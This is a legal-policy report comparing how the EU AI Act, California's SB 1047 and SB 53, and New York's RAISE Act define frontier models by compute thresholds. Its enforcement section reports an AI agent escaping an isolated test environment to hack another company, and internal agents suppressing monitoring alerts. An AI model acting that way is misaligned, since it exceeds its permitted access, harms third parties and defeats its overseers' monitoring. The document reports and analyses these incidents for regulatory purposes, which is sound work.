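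"Significant generality" is vague in the strict sense, so the Commission added a numerical threshold in guidelines published in July 2025. Under this indicative test, a model is general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A model that only transcribes speech does not qualify, however much computing its training used, because its range of tasks is too narrow. A model below the threshold may still qualify if it is general enough. The threshold helps developers predict the Commission's view, but it does not replace the Act's definition.

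Providers of general-purpose models must document them, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties, including evaluating the models' safety, reporting serious incidents and ensuring cybersecurity. This category covers models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51 presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the lower figure of 10^23.

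A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10^25 FLOP or learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. The threshold therefore makes clear who must notify, but the final classification depends on judgement. The threshold's certainty also depends on how people count FLOP.

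The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months. They can extend this period by another three months. Passing a delegated act is quicker than amending the AI Act. If a criminal ban used the same procedure, officials could widen the offence without a new vote in any legislature.

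Under the July 2025 guidelines, a company that fine-tunes someone else's general-purpose model also becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original model. If the company cannot find out the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk. A company that exceeds the threshold has duties only for its own modification.

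The hospital researcher's fine-tuning falls far below the threshold of a third of 10^23 FLOP. If her machine performed 4 × 10^14 operations per second for four hours, it used about 6 × 10^18 FLOP, and the threshold is more than 5,000 times that. Her lawyer can settle the question under this rule with a few minutes of arithmetic, which isn't possible under the test clause.

### Fines and who pays them

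Article 99 sets the maximum fines for AI systems, and Article 101 sets them for general-purpose models.

| Infringement | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Using or supplying a prohibited system | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Breaching most other duties for AI systems | €15 million or 3% |
| Giving authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information | €7.5 million or 1% |
| Breaching the rules for general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% |

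The higher figure normally applies, so a company with a turnover of €1 billion could be fined up to €70 million for a prohibited practice. For small and medium-sized businesses, Article 99 uses the lower figure, so one with a turnover of €10 million could be fined at most €700,000. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. By October, incidents at AI laboratories were already testing enforcement, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

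The fines apply to "operators", mainly the providers and deployers of AI. An individual, such as a self-employed developer who sells a recruitment tool, can be an operator, but an employee normally is not. The hospital would be responsible for the researcher's tool. If the hospital were a public body, national law would determine whether it could be fined.

The Act contains no prison terms, but Article 99(1) requires member states to lay down penalties, and according to a recital of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), these may be "of a criminal nature". That phrase also covers some heavy administrative fines, which European courts treat as criminal in nature, but it seems to leave room for national offences. A member state that jailed people for infringements would be implementing EU law, so the Charter's legality principle would apply. The regression dispute could then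 reach a criminal court, where a risk analyst might reasonably argue that she could not have foreseen the answer to a question on which the Commission's own departments disagreed.

### The 2026 amendment

Regulation 2026/1744, part of a package to simplify EU digital law, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the main duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

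The European Union also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for many systems built on a general-purpose model developed by the system's provider or another company in the same group. The office can inspect premises and impose the fines in Article 99. It can also charge a company up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day it delays complying. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the penalty.

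The amendment added two prohibited practices, which apply from 2 December 2026. They concern AI that generates sexual material depicting children, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider infringes the ban if generating such material is the system's intended purpose, or if it is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. A user infringes it only by using the system for the purpose of generating or manipulating such material. The drafters did not need a sharper definition of AI for this, because the output and the purpose mostly determine what is banned.

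Legislators also rewrote the definition of "safety component" because they found the old one too unclear for providers to classify their products. They did not amend Article 3(1), Article 3(63) or the 10^25 threshold. The banks had asked for clarification of Article 3(1) less than two months before the European Parliament adopted its position, but the final text did not resolve the dispute over regression.

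### References to the Court of Justice

National courts can ask the Court of Justice how to interpret the Act, but none appears to have asked about Article 3(1). In the earliest known case, a mobile phone company sued a customer in Sofia over unpaid bills. According to Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision-making* (2025), the customer argued that the company's automatic billing was automated decision-making covered by Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI. Several of the 17 questions the Sofia court referred mention an "Article 3(1)", but they mean articles of two consumer protection directives, not the AI Act (*Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA*, Official Journal of the European Union, 2025).

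The same court sent another request in that dispute in July 2025. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected it as manifestly inadmissible on 18 December because it did not contain enough information (*Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II*, 2026).

The pending dispute between two Bulgarian insurers comes closer to testing the definition of an AI system. It involves an expert's software that simulates a road accident from data the expert enters, as MLex reported in *Bulgarian questions on ‘high-risk AI’ reach top EU court* (2026). The question, as EU Law Radar reproduces it, concerns a program that "generates automated outcomes or uses elements of artificial intelligence". A program can generate automated outcomes without inferring anything, as a pocket calculator does. The judges might therefore have to explain what makes software an AI system before they can decide whether this software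 is high-risk. They could also avoid defining an AI system by reading the list of high-risk uses literally, which would leave out an expert's tool. In that case, a bank that uses the same scorecard in Vienna and Milan could still receive different answers from the two national authorities about whether it is an AI system.

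## How did California's SB 1047 and the laws after it define frontier models?

California's Senate Bill 1047, introduced by Senator Scott Wiener, would have applied only to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and to expensive modifications of those models. A bank that may be unsure whether its scorecard is an AI system under EU law would have known that this bill didn't cover it. The state legislature passed the bill in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Later laws in California and New York kept its main numerical threshold, and its text shows fairly well which questions such a threshold can settle.

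### A broad definition and a narrow one

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) starts with a broad definition of AI that, like the EU's, depends on whether a system can infer how to generate outputs. The day before vetoing the bill, Newsom signed AB 2885, which put the same wording into several of California's legal codes. According to AI Law Wiki's *California AB 2885*, that statute mainly supplies a definition, and enforcement depends on the laws that use it. One such law, on marking AI-generated content, repeats the definition but applies only to providers with more than a million monthly visitors or users (FindLaw's *California Code, Business and Professions Code* (2025)).

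SB 1047 narrowed the definition in a similar way. Its duties applied to developers of a "covered model", which a developer could create by either of two routes:

- training a model with more than 10^26 operations, at a computing cost above $100 million
- fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a computing cost above $10 million

The cost test made a model's status depend on market prices. Suppose a cloud company charges $2 an hour for a chip that performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second, or 1.44 × 10^18 an hour. A training run of just over 10^26 operations then takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $139 million, so the bill covers the model. If the price falls to $1 an hour, the same run costs about $69 million and the bill does not apply.

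A court might have compared this with the Oklahoma wage law in *Connally*, which failed because contractors could not identify a single "current rate" of pay. Cloud prices vary too, but SB 1047 specified the average price at the start of training and accepted the developer's own reasonable estimate, so a company could work out before training whether the law would cover its model.

At $2 an hour, three models would fare as follows.

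| Model | Operations | Computing cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large company's new general-purpose model | 2 × 10^26 | $278 million | Covered model |
| A second company's fine-tuned version of it | 4 × 10^25 | $56 million | Covered model, so the second company is a developer too |
| The hospital's X-ray sorting tool | 6 × 10^18 | $8 | Not a covered model |

The hospital researcher's lawyer could answer her question without knowing the exact figures. The bed formula might or might not count as AI under the broad definition, but the lawyer's answer would be the same either way.

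From 2027, a state agency would have reset both operation counts every year, subject to approval by a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. It could not have lowered the dollar amounts, which would have changed only with inflation. Officials would therefore have had some room to keep up with the technology, but they could not have extended the bill to an $8 training run.

According to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, an earlier draft of the bill included a looser alternative to the 10^26 threshold, based on what one could reasonably expect of a model. That test could have covered an efficient model that matched larger ones with less computing, but its developer would have had to predict how a court would judge the comparison. The final text dropped the test, which lost that coverage but made the law much easier to apply.

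### Terms the numbers did not settle

The large company in the table would have known that SB 1047 applied to it, but it would have been less sure what the bill required.

SB 1047's duties extended to "covered model derivatives". These included exact copies, copies combined with other software, copies modified in ways other than fine-tuning, and some fine-tuned copies. The final text counted a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this excluded a copy that a criminal had cheaply fine-tuned to remove its safeguards. Yet the bill elsewhere required developers to plan for modifications after training, and it listed the removal of safeguards as an example. A lawyer might also have argued that the cheap copy counted as one "combined with other software", since almost no one runs a model without other software.

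The $10 million figure came from amendments that Wiener made in August 2024. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for an organisation that supported the bill, explained that people who spent less than this on fine-tuning would have no obligations. That was a sensible answer to the concerns of small companies and academics. Repeating the figure in the definition of derivatives, which determined what the original developer had to guard against, may have been a mistake.

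Derivatives worried companies that publish downloadable models, because they cannot recall or supervise the copies. The bill's shutdown requirement covered only copies the developer controlled, but the duty to take reasonable care against dangerous derivatives had no such limit. The August amendments helped somewhat by covering only harms that the developer's own work had caused or "materially enabled". Calvin said a developer would not be liable if the attacker could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch.

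The bill defined "critical harm" partly in precise terms and partly in open ones. The definition covered "mass casualties" from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, without specifying a number of victims. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model that acted with little human oversight and did what would be a serious crime if a person did it. Finally, it included "other grave harms" of comparable severity. This phrase resembles the clause about risk that the Supreme Court struck down in *Johnson*, though drafters have reason to add one because they can't foresee every kind of disaster. The bill listed the specific harms in separate provisions and allowed a court to sever invalid parts, so those harms would probably have survived a similar ruling.

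Vaguer still was the rule that a developer could not release a covered model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The bill gave no probability. American courts sometimes test whether a person was careless by asking whether a precaution would have cost less than the chance of harm multiplied by the size of the loss:

cost of precaution < probability × loss

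If the possible loss is $10 billion and its probability is one in 10,000, the right-hand side is $1 million. A court using this test would expect the developer to take a precaution that cost $500,000 and removed the risk. But two honest experts might estimate the probability of a catastrophe from a new model at one in 1,000 and one in a million, which would make the right-hand side $10 million and $10,000 respectively. The formula is clear enough, but a developer cannot use it to decide on precautions without a reliable figure for the probability.

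The bill required "reasonable care" to prevent these risks. In deciding whether a developer had taken it, a court would have considered four things:

- the quality of its safety protocol
- how faithfully it had followed the protocol
- how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models
- how rigorously it had investigated and managed the risks

None was conclusive. Before the August amendments, the standard was "reasonable assurance", which sounded more like a promise that nothing would go wrong. Calvin defended the new phrase as the most common standard in existing tort law, the law of civil wrongs. He was right, but for doctors and drivers, much of the phrase's meaning comes from long professional practice and many decided cases. The first company to train a model of a new size would have had neither to go by, and perhaps no comparable developer.

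The final text also told courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes. Such an instruction is normal in regulation but would be alarming in a law that imprisoned people. Judges at the International Criminal Court, for example, must interpret definitions of crimes narrowly.

Anthropic, one of the companies the bill would have covered, concluded after the amendments that the benefits probably outweighed the costs, though it still found some aspects "concerning or ambiguous to us" (West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024)). Other critics were more concerned with the bill's burden than its wording. The Carnegie Endowment recalled objections to the new liability for harms, the shutdown requirement and the rule that cloud companies must identify certain customers. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House of Representatives, called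 the bill "ill-informed" (KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom’s Desk as ‘Ill-Informed’* (2024)). Senator Scott Wiener called it a "light touch" measure that turned the largest companies' voluntary commitments into law, according to a press release from his office.

### Perjury and the August amendments

Until August 2024, the bill would have required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, which carries up to four years in prison in California. Although the bill otherwise regulated companies, the person who signed the certificate could therefore have gone to prison. Opponents feared that developers might face charges after vouching for a model that later behaved unexpectedly.

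Wiener's side replied that opponents had misrepresented the provision. Perjury requires a person to state something they know is false, so an honest mistake about a model would not have been a crime. This was a good answer for most cases, but the fear had some basis. An executive who certified "reasonable assurance" while her own engineers disagreed about a model's safety could not be sure how a prosecutor would describe her state of mind, because the standard was unclear.

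Wiener removed the threat by amending the bill to require developers to send the state's Attorney General an annual statement of compliance, signed by the chief technology officer or a more senior executive. TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* noted that such statements do not carry the same legal weight as sworn ones. In Calvin's summary, the bill now imposed "no new criminal liability", although existing law on giving false documents to a public agency still applied.

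The amendments also limited the main civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. For a first violation, the maximum was 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and for later ones it was 30%. The large company in the table would have risked about $28 million for a first violation and $83 million for a later one. The Attorney General could also have sought damages or a court order, so even a violation that hurt nobody might have led to a lawsuit.

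### The Governor's veto

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom criticised the definition's focus on size and cost, but did not call it unclear. He asked whether a law should select models by the cost and number of computations needed to develop them or by their actual risks. He argued that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a company used a model in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

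JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024) gives the second objection, over-breadth, in its headline, but the first was that the bill was under-inclusive. Both concern how well the covered models matched the dangerous ones, which is a separate question from whether the definition was clear.

The objection about small models is more serious than the one about basic functions, which suits a law on unfair decisions better than a law on catastrophes. A model that can explain how to make a biological weapon is no safer when a restaurant uses it to write menus. Newsom's alternative also had a drawback that he did not discuss in his message. A developer can count operations before training begins, but can find out what a model can do only by testing it afterwards. A law that covered models according to their actual risks might fit its purpose better but give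 the people it bound much less warning.

In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Zvi Mowshowitz replied that the bill mostly required a company to have, disclose and follow a safety policy. A year later, Newsom signed a law based on that idea.

### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics to study the question. Their work, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach. On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026.

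The new law kept the figure of 10^26 but dropped the cost test. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines a frontier model as a "foundation model" trained with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model must be trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. These conditions are vague in the strict sense. The statute does not settle how broad the data set must be, so a company that used 2 × 10^26 operations to train a model of protein structures could argue that its data set was too narrow. This vagueness will rarely matter for the chatbots that legislators had in mind.

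Fine-tuned models are harder to classify. The count of operations must include the original training run and any later fine-tuning that the developer applies to an earlier model. On one reading, the hospital's tool would be a frontier model if the researcher had fine-tuned a downloaded model that was trained with more than 10^26 operations. She would still probably not be a "frontier developer", because that term covers a person who has used, or intends to use, that much computing herself. The second company in the table, which used 4 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune another company's model, would probably not be a frontier developer either, although SB 1047 would have covered it.

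SB 53 places extra duties on "large frontier developers", those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. According to California State Assembly analyses, an earlier version set the threshold at $100 million to spare smaller startups, and the legislature later raised it to answer opponents. A company can determine its revenue from its accounts, but it may not know until January whether the extra duties apply to it.

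The legislature also replaced several of SB 1047's open-ended terms. "Catastrophic risk" now means a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. Unlike SB 1047, the definition has no catch-all for other grave harms. The legislature also dropped the general duty of reasonable care and the ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

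Under California's SB 53, a large frontier developer must publish a framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and it must comply with that framework, so the company writes much of its own rule. Outsiders can check whether a company kept a promise to run a named test before each release, but a promise only to take "appropriate steps" leaves little to enforce. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened SB 53, while the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praised the law for its limited reach.

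Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, but the civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation applies only to large frontier developers. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue could break those rules without risking that penalty.

Legislators left Newsom's objection about small models open. They acknowledged in the statute's findings that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future and that more legislation may then be necessary. Newsom accepted much the same threshold he had rejected a year earlier, most likely because crossing it now had lighter consequences.

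The 10^26 threshold will also cover more companies as computing gets cheaper. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) calls this "scope creep". To deal with it, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. It must consider whether people can tell before training that the law will apply to them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. These are also good criteria for any criminal scope clause. The department can only make recommendations, so changing the definitions requires a vote of the legislature. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General, who enforces the law, change who it covered.

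### New York's RAISE Act

New York eventually adopted almost the same definition. Its RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, originally required both 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs. It also covered smaller models trained with the help of a larger one, a method called "knowledge distillation", if they had "similar or equivalent capabilities" and cost more than $5 million (Counsel Stack's *§ 1420. Definitions*). This partly addressed Newsom's worry about small models, but it relied on a vague comparison between two models' abilities.

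When Hochul signed the RAISE Act, she objected in her memorandum that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 removed the provision on distillation and copied most of California's definitions. They also cut the maximum penalties by nine tenths, so that a first violation now costs at most $1 million and a later one at most $3 million (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*).

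The table compares SB 53 with the amended Act, whose text appears in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Frontier model | Foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Same |
| Revenue test for a large developer | More than $500 million in the previous year, including affiliates | Same |
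| Duties of every frontier developer | Publish a report with each new model, report critical incidents within 15 days, make no materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Same, but report incidents within 72 hours |
| Further duties of large developers | Publish and follow a safety framework, send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Same, and file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs |
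| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation; $1,000 a day for failing to file |
| Who pays | Large developers | Large developers |

New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state, but only for their academic research on AI models. It also created an office in its Department of Financial Services that can make rules and consider additional reporting requirements, so the duties may grow without a new statute.

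Even the second attempt has a drafting flaw. The daily penalty for failing to file applies to "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model". The Act defines "large frontier developer" and "frontier model", but not "large frontier model". Read alone, the sentence might seem to cover a shop that operates someone else's chatbot. The rest of the section places the duty to file on large developers, so a court would almost certainly read the penalty the same way, but the remaining doubt would be more serious in a criminal statute.

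The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law. According to the Reason Foundation, a Michigan bill bases its scope on spending rather than computing power, covering any developer that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model. A company could therefore be covered by one state's law but not another's, much as the hospital researcher was a criminal in State A but not in State B.

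### Enforcement and federal law in 2026

No penalty under SB 53 had been publicly reported by early December 2026. The largest case against an AI developer in California relied on older law. On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over an incident in July, when one of its AI agents escaped from an isolated test environment and hacked into another company, Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reported that Bonta alleged OpenAI had misled the public about safety and that its conduct was a public nuisance. He wants a court to order changes and make the company give up profits from practices he called risky. OpenAI responded that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

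It is doubtful whether the hack was a "critical safety incident" under SB 53. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts only if it involves more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A model's deception of its developer can count too if it is meant to subvert monitoring. Boone reports that Bonta also cited OpenAI's discovery that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts, which is closer to this category. But the deception must show "materially increased catastrophic risk", which nobody can calculate from a count of operations, and it must occur outside a test designed to elicit it.

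Public nuisance, the civil counterpart of the offence in the English case about salt in an envelope, is a much vaguer concept than anything in SB 53. SB 53 leaves other laws in place, so its careful definitions do not protect a developer from a claim under a vaguer one. They may even make such a claim more attractive to a prosecutor, because the older law can offer remedies beyond a capped penalty. At the start of December, Bonta and a state senator also introduced a bill to slow AI development with "speed limits" (CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026)).

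No federal statute appears to have overridden these laws. An executive order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order cannot repeal a state statute, so the agencies would need a court or Congress to override one. SB 53 gives way wherever federal law preempts it. Its scope may also change. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) lists which companies the law should cover among the choices California still faces in implementing it.

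### Definitions and civil penalties

The numerical thresholds provide nearly all the certainty about which companies these laws cover. Because of them, a hospital researcher, someone programming for homework and almost every other user of AI can quickly tell that they aren't covered, and this would still be true if the laws carried prison terms.

The definitions do much more to clarify who is covered than what a covered company must do. If a legislature had added a prison term to SB 1047's rule on unreasonable risk, an engineer at a large laboratory would have known that the rule applied to her employer's model, but not whether releasing it was a crime. SB 53 is clearer, since a company can tell whether it has published a report or missed a 15-day deadline. But SB 53 also requires a company to follow its own framework. It would be strange to make a breach of that duty a crime, because the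 company would in effect be writing the criminal law for its staff and could change it the following month.

Civil penalties reduce the precision that American courts demand, as in *Hoffman Estates*, without making any of this wording clearer. Because the penalties fall on companies, the Attorney General can seek $1 million from a developer without deciding whether the fault lay with its chief executive, its safety team or the contractor who labelled the data. A drafter who copied the 10^26 threshold into the test clause would exempt the hospital researcher, but would still have to decide whether a night-shift technician at the data centre "takes part" in a forbidden training run.

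## How certain is a line drawn by computing power?

A technician at a data centre can tell that a training run is forbidden only if somebody has counted its operations. Engineers do not usually count them one by one. For an ordinary language model, they estimate the total from the model's design:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model. Tokens are the pieces of text the model processes, each typically a short word or part of a longer one. Predicting the next token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations per parameter.

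Suppose a company trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The run is well above the EU's threshold of 10^25 but uses only about a third of the computation needed to reach California's 10^26.

An inspector can check this figure against the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran and the operations each one actually performed per second. If the chips average 4 × 10^14 operations per second, 25,000 of them need about 42 days for this run. A company that reported only a tenth of the computation would have trouble explaining how it used the chips for the other five weeks. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 accept both methods and tolerate an error of up to 30%.

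An outsider who relies on a model's advertised size can overestimate the computing power used to train it. Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those parameters count in the formula. If the company's model used 50 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, the run would take 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP, below both thresholds.

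### What to count

The usual method is to add up the computing used in two stages of training, according to *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. In pretraining, the long first stage, a model learns to predict text. Post-training covers what follows, including reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as maths problems and the training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Epoch AI warns that rules often leave out distillation, synthetic data (training text that another model wrote) and models that score the attempts, though these can also use a lot of computing and improve capabilities.

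These omissions could decide whether California's law covers the company. In the hypothetical breakdown below, generating a token takes two operations per parameter, and training on it takes six more.

| Work | Operations per parameter and token × parameters × tokens | FLOP | Does SB 53 count it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main pretraining run | 6 × 400 billion × 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts | 8 × 400 billion × 12 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes |
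| Synthetic text from a larger model | 2 × 2 trillion × 5 trillion | 2.0 × 10^25 | Unclear |
| An earlier attempt that the company abandoned | 6 × 400 billion × 5 trillion | 1.2 × 10^25 | Unclear |

SB 53 expressly counts both the original run and reinforcement learning, which together total 7.4 × 10^25 FLOP, below the threshold. Adding the two unclear items brings the total to 10.6 × 10^25 FLOP and makes the company a frontier developer. Adding only one of them would leave the total just short of the threshold.

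Under a recital of the EU's AI Act, a model's computing total includes the computation used for activities intended to enhance its capabilities before deployment, such as synthetic data generation. The recital does not mention failed training runs. A regulator could argue that the company intended an abandoned run to produce a better model, and the company could reply that nothing from that run survives in the model it released.

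Distillation, in which a small model is trained on a large model's output, is harder to count fairly. The small model can gain some of the large model's abilities with little computation. Counting the operations used to generate the output still leaves out those used to train the large model, which may be far more numerous. New York once had a provision for this but removed it.

Developers can also merge two models by averaging their parameters, which takes almost no computing. If each model took 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, the merged model's total could be 6 × 10^25 or 12 × 10^25, depending on whether the training of one or both is counted. Only the higher figure exceeds California's threshold. SB 53 refers to changes that a developer makes to "a preceding foundation model", which fits a merged model awkwardly because it has two predecessors.

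When several companies modify a model in turn, the total computation used to train it can grow without anyone becoming responsible for that total. Under the EU's one-third rule, four companies could each add 10^25 FLOP to the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP model. The final version would have taken more than twice the original computation, but none of the four would have become a provider.

The format of the numbers matters mostly to outsiders trying to estimate how much computing a company used. Chips can store each number in 16 bits or, less precisely, in 8, and a multiplication counts as one operation either way. But chips perform 8-bit operations faster, so an inspector who knows only how long the chips ran may miscount the operations by a factor of two or more. In the comments on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum thread, one participant estimated that some of Anthropic's Opus models took 3 ×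 10^26 operations in an 8-bit format. After Anthropic disclosed lower figures, he concluded that the company had probably used 16 bits. The format could also matter legally, because California counts "integer or floating-point operations", whereas the AI Act counts only floating-point ones. A company that managed to train a model with whole numbers could argue that it had used hardly any FLOP under the AI Act.

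Most of these disputes change the count by a factor of two or three. The hospital researcher used about 6 × 10^18 FLOP, so her lawyer could be wrong by a factor of a thousand and she would still be far below the EU's threshold. A drafter could settle nearly all the disputes with a page of counting rules. Until then, the uncertainty affects a few large companies, which can stay well below the threshold if they want to be safe.

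### Capable models below the threshold

Lawmakers chose computing power because it used to track capability fairly well. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) explains that a model's prediction error falls predictably, following a power law, as the model's size, training data and computation grow. But this relationship holds only for a given training method, and developers keep finding better ones.

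On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that some of these models had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities and some had used considerably less than 10^26 FLOP. backslashN reports that the figures include post-training. McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. SB 53's 10^26 threshold for a frontier model is therefore precise but excludes some models that were at the frontier when they came out.

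IT之家 also reports that McCandlish thinks reliance on this threshold left the Hugging Face hack unregulated. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not apply to the hack. The law's narrow definition of a critical safety incident might have excluded it even without the threshold. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers since June, which McCandlish expects would affect his own company more than most.

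A lower threshold would help for a while. The same forum participant guessed that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that improvements in 2026 made training about three times as efficient. If he is right, a company could now build an equally capable model with 10^26 FLOP. Two more improvements of that size would reduce the figure to about 1.1 × 10^25, and a third would put it below the EU's threshold as well. The law would then miss some highly capable models, and as computing got cheaper, it would also cover companies whose models were unremarkable by then.

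Training thresholds also do not count the computation used to run a model. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and more steps often produce better answers. If the 400-billion-parameter model writes a million tokens of reasoning, it uses about 8 × 10^17 FLOP on one question. A customer who pays for a hundred such attempts and keeps the best may get a much better result, but the computation used to train the model stays the same.

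Caputo (2025) argued in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that this shift undermines laws based on the scale of pretraining. He also thought pretraining might be "hitting a wall", which later evidence contradicts. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's prediction error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. But Caputo's concern about thresholds does not depend on pretraining having stalled. Epoch AI reported in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on its capabilities index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, and that the acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

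### Perplexity as an alternative

In late 2026, OpenAI proposed limits that would depend partly on how well a model predicts text. At each point in a test document, the model assigns a probability *p* to the token that comes next. Its loss on that token is −ln *p*, which is small when *p* is close to one and large when *p* is close to zero. The average over the document is the pretraining loss, or log-perplexity. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69.

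In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers use this measure to compare models and set shared safety standards. The scores he released fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, a 2022 model, to under 0.8 for the newest models (Stanciuc 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). He expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.7. Developers would promise not to go below an agreed score until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

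OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman backed the measure on 30 November in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the limit.

The measure's main advantage over counting FLOP is that it accounts for more efficient training. If a new method lets a company reach a loss of 0.75 with a third of the computation, the FLOP count falls by two thirds but the score is still 0.75. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commenter who considers perplexity "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason.

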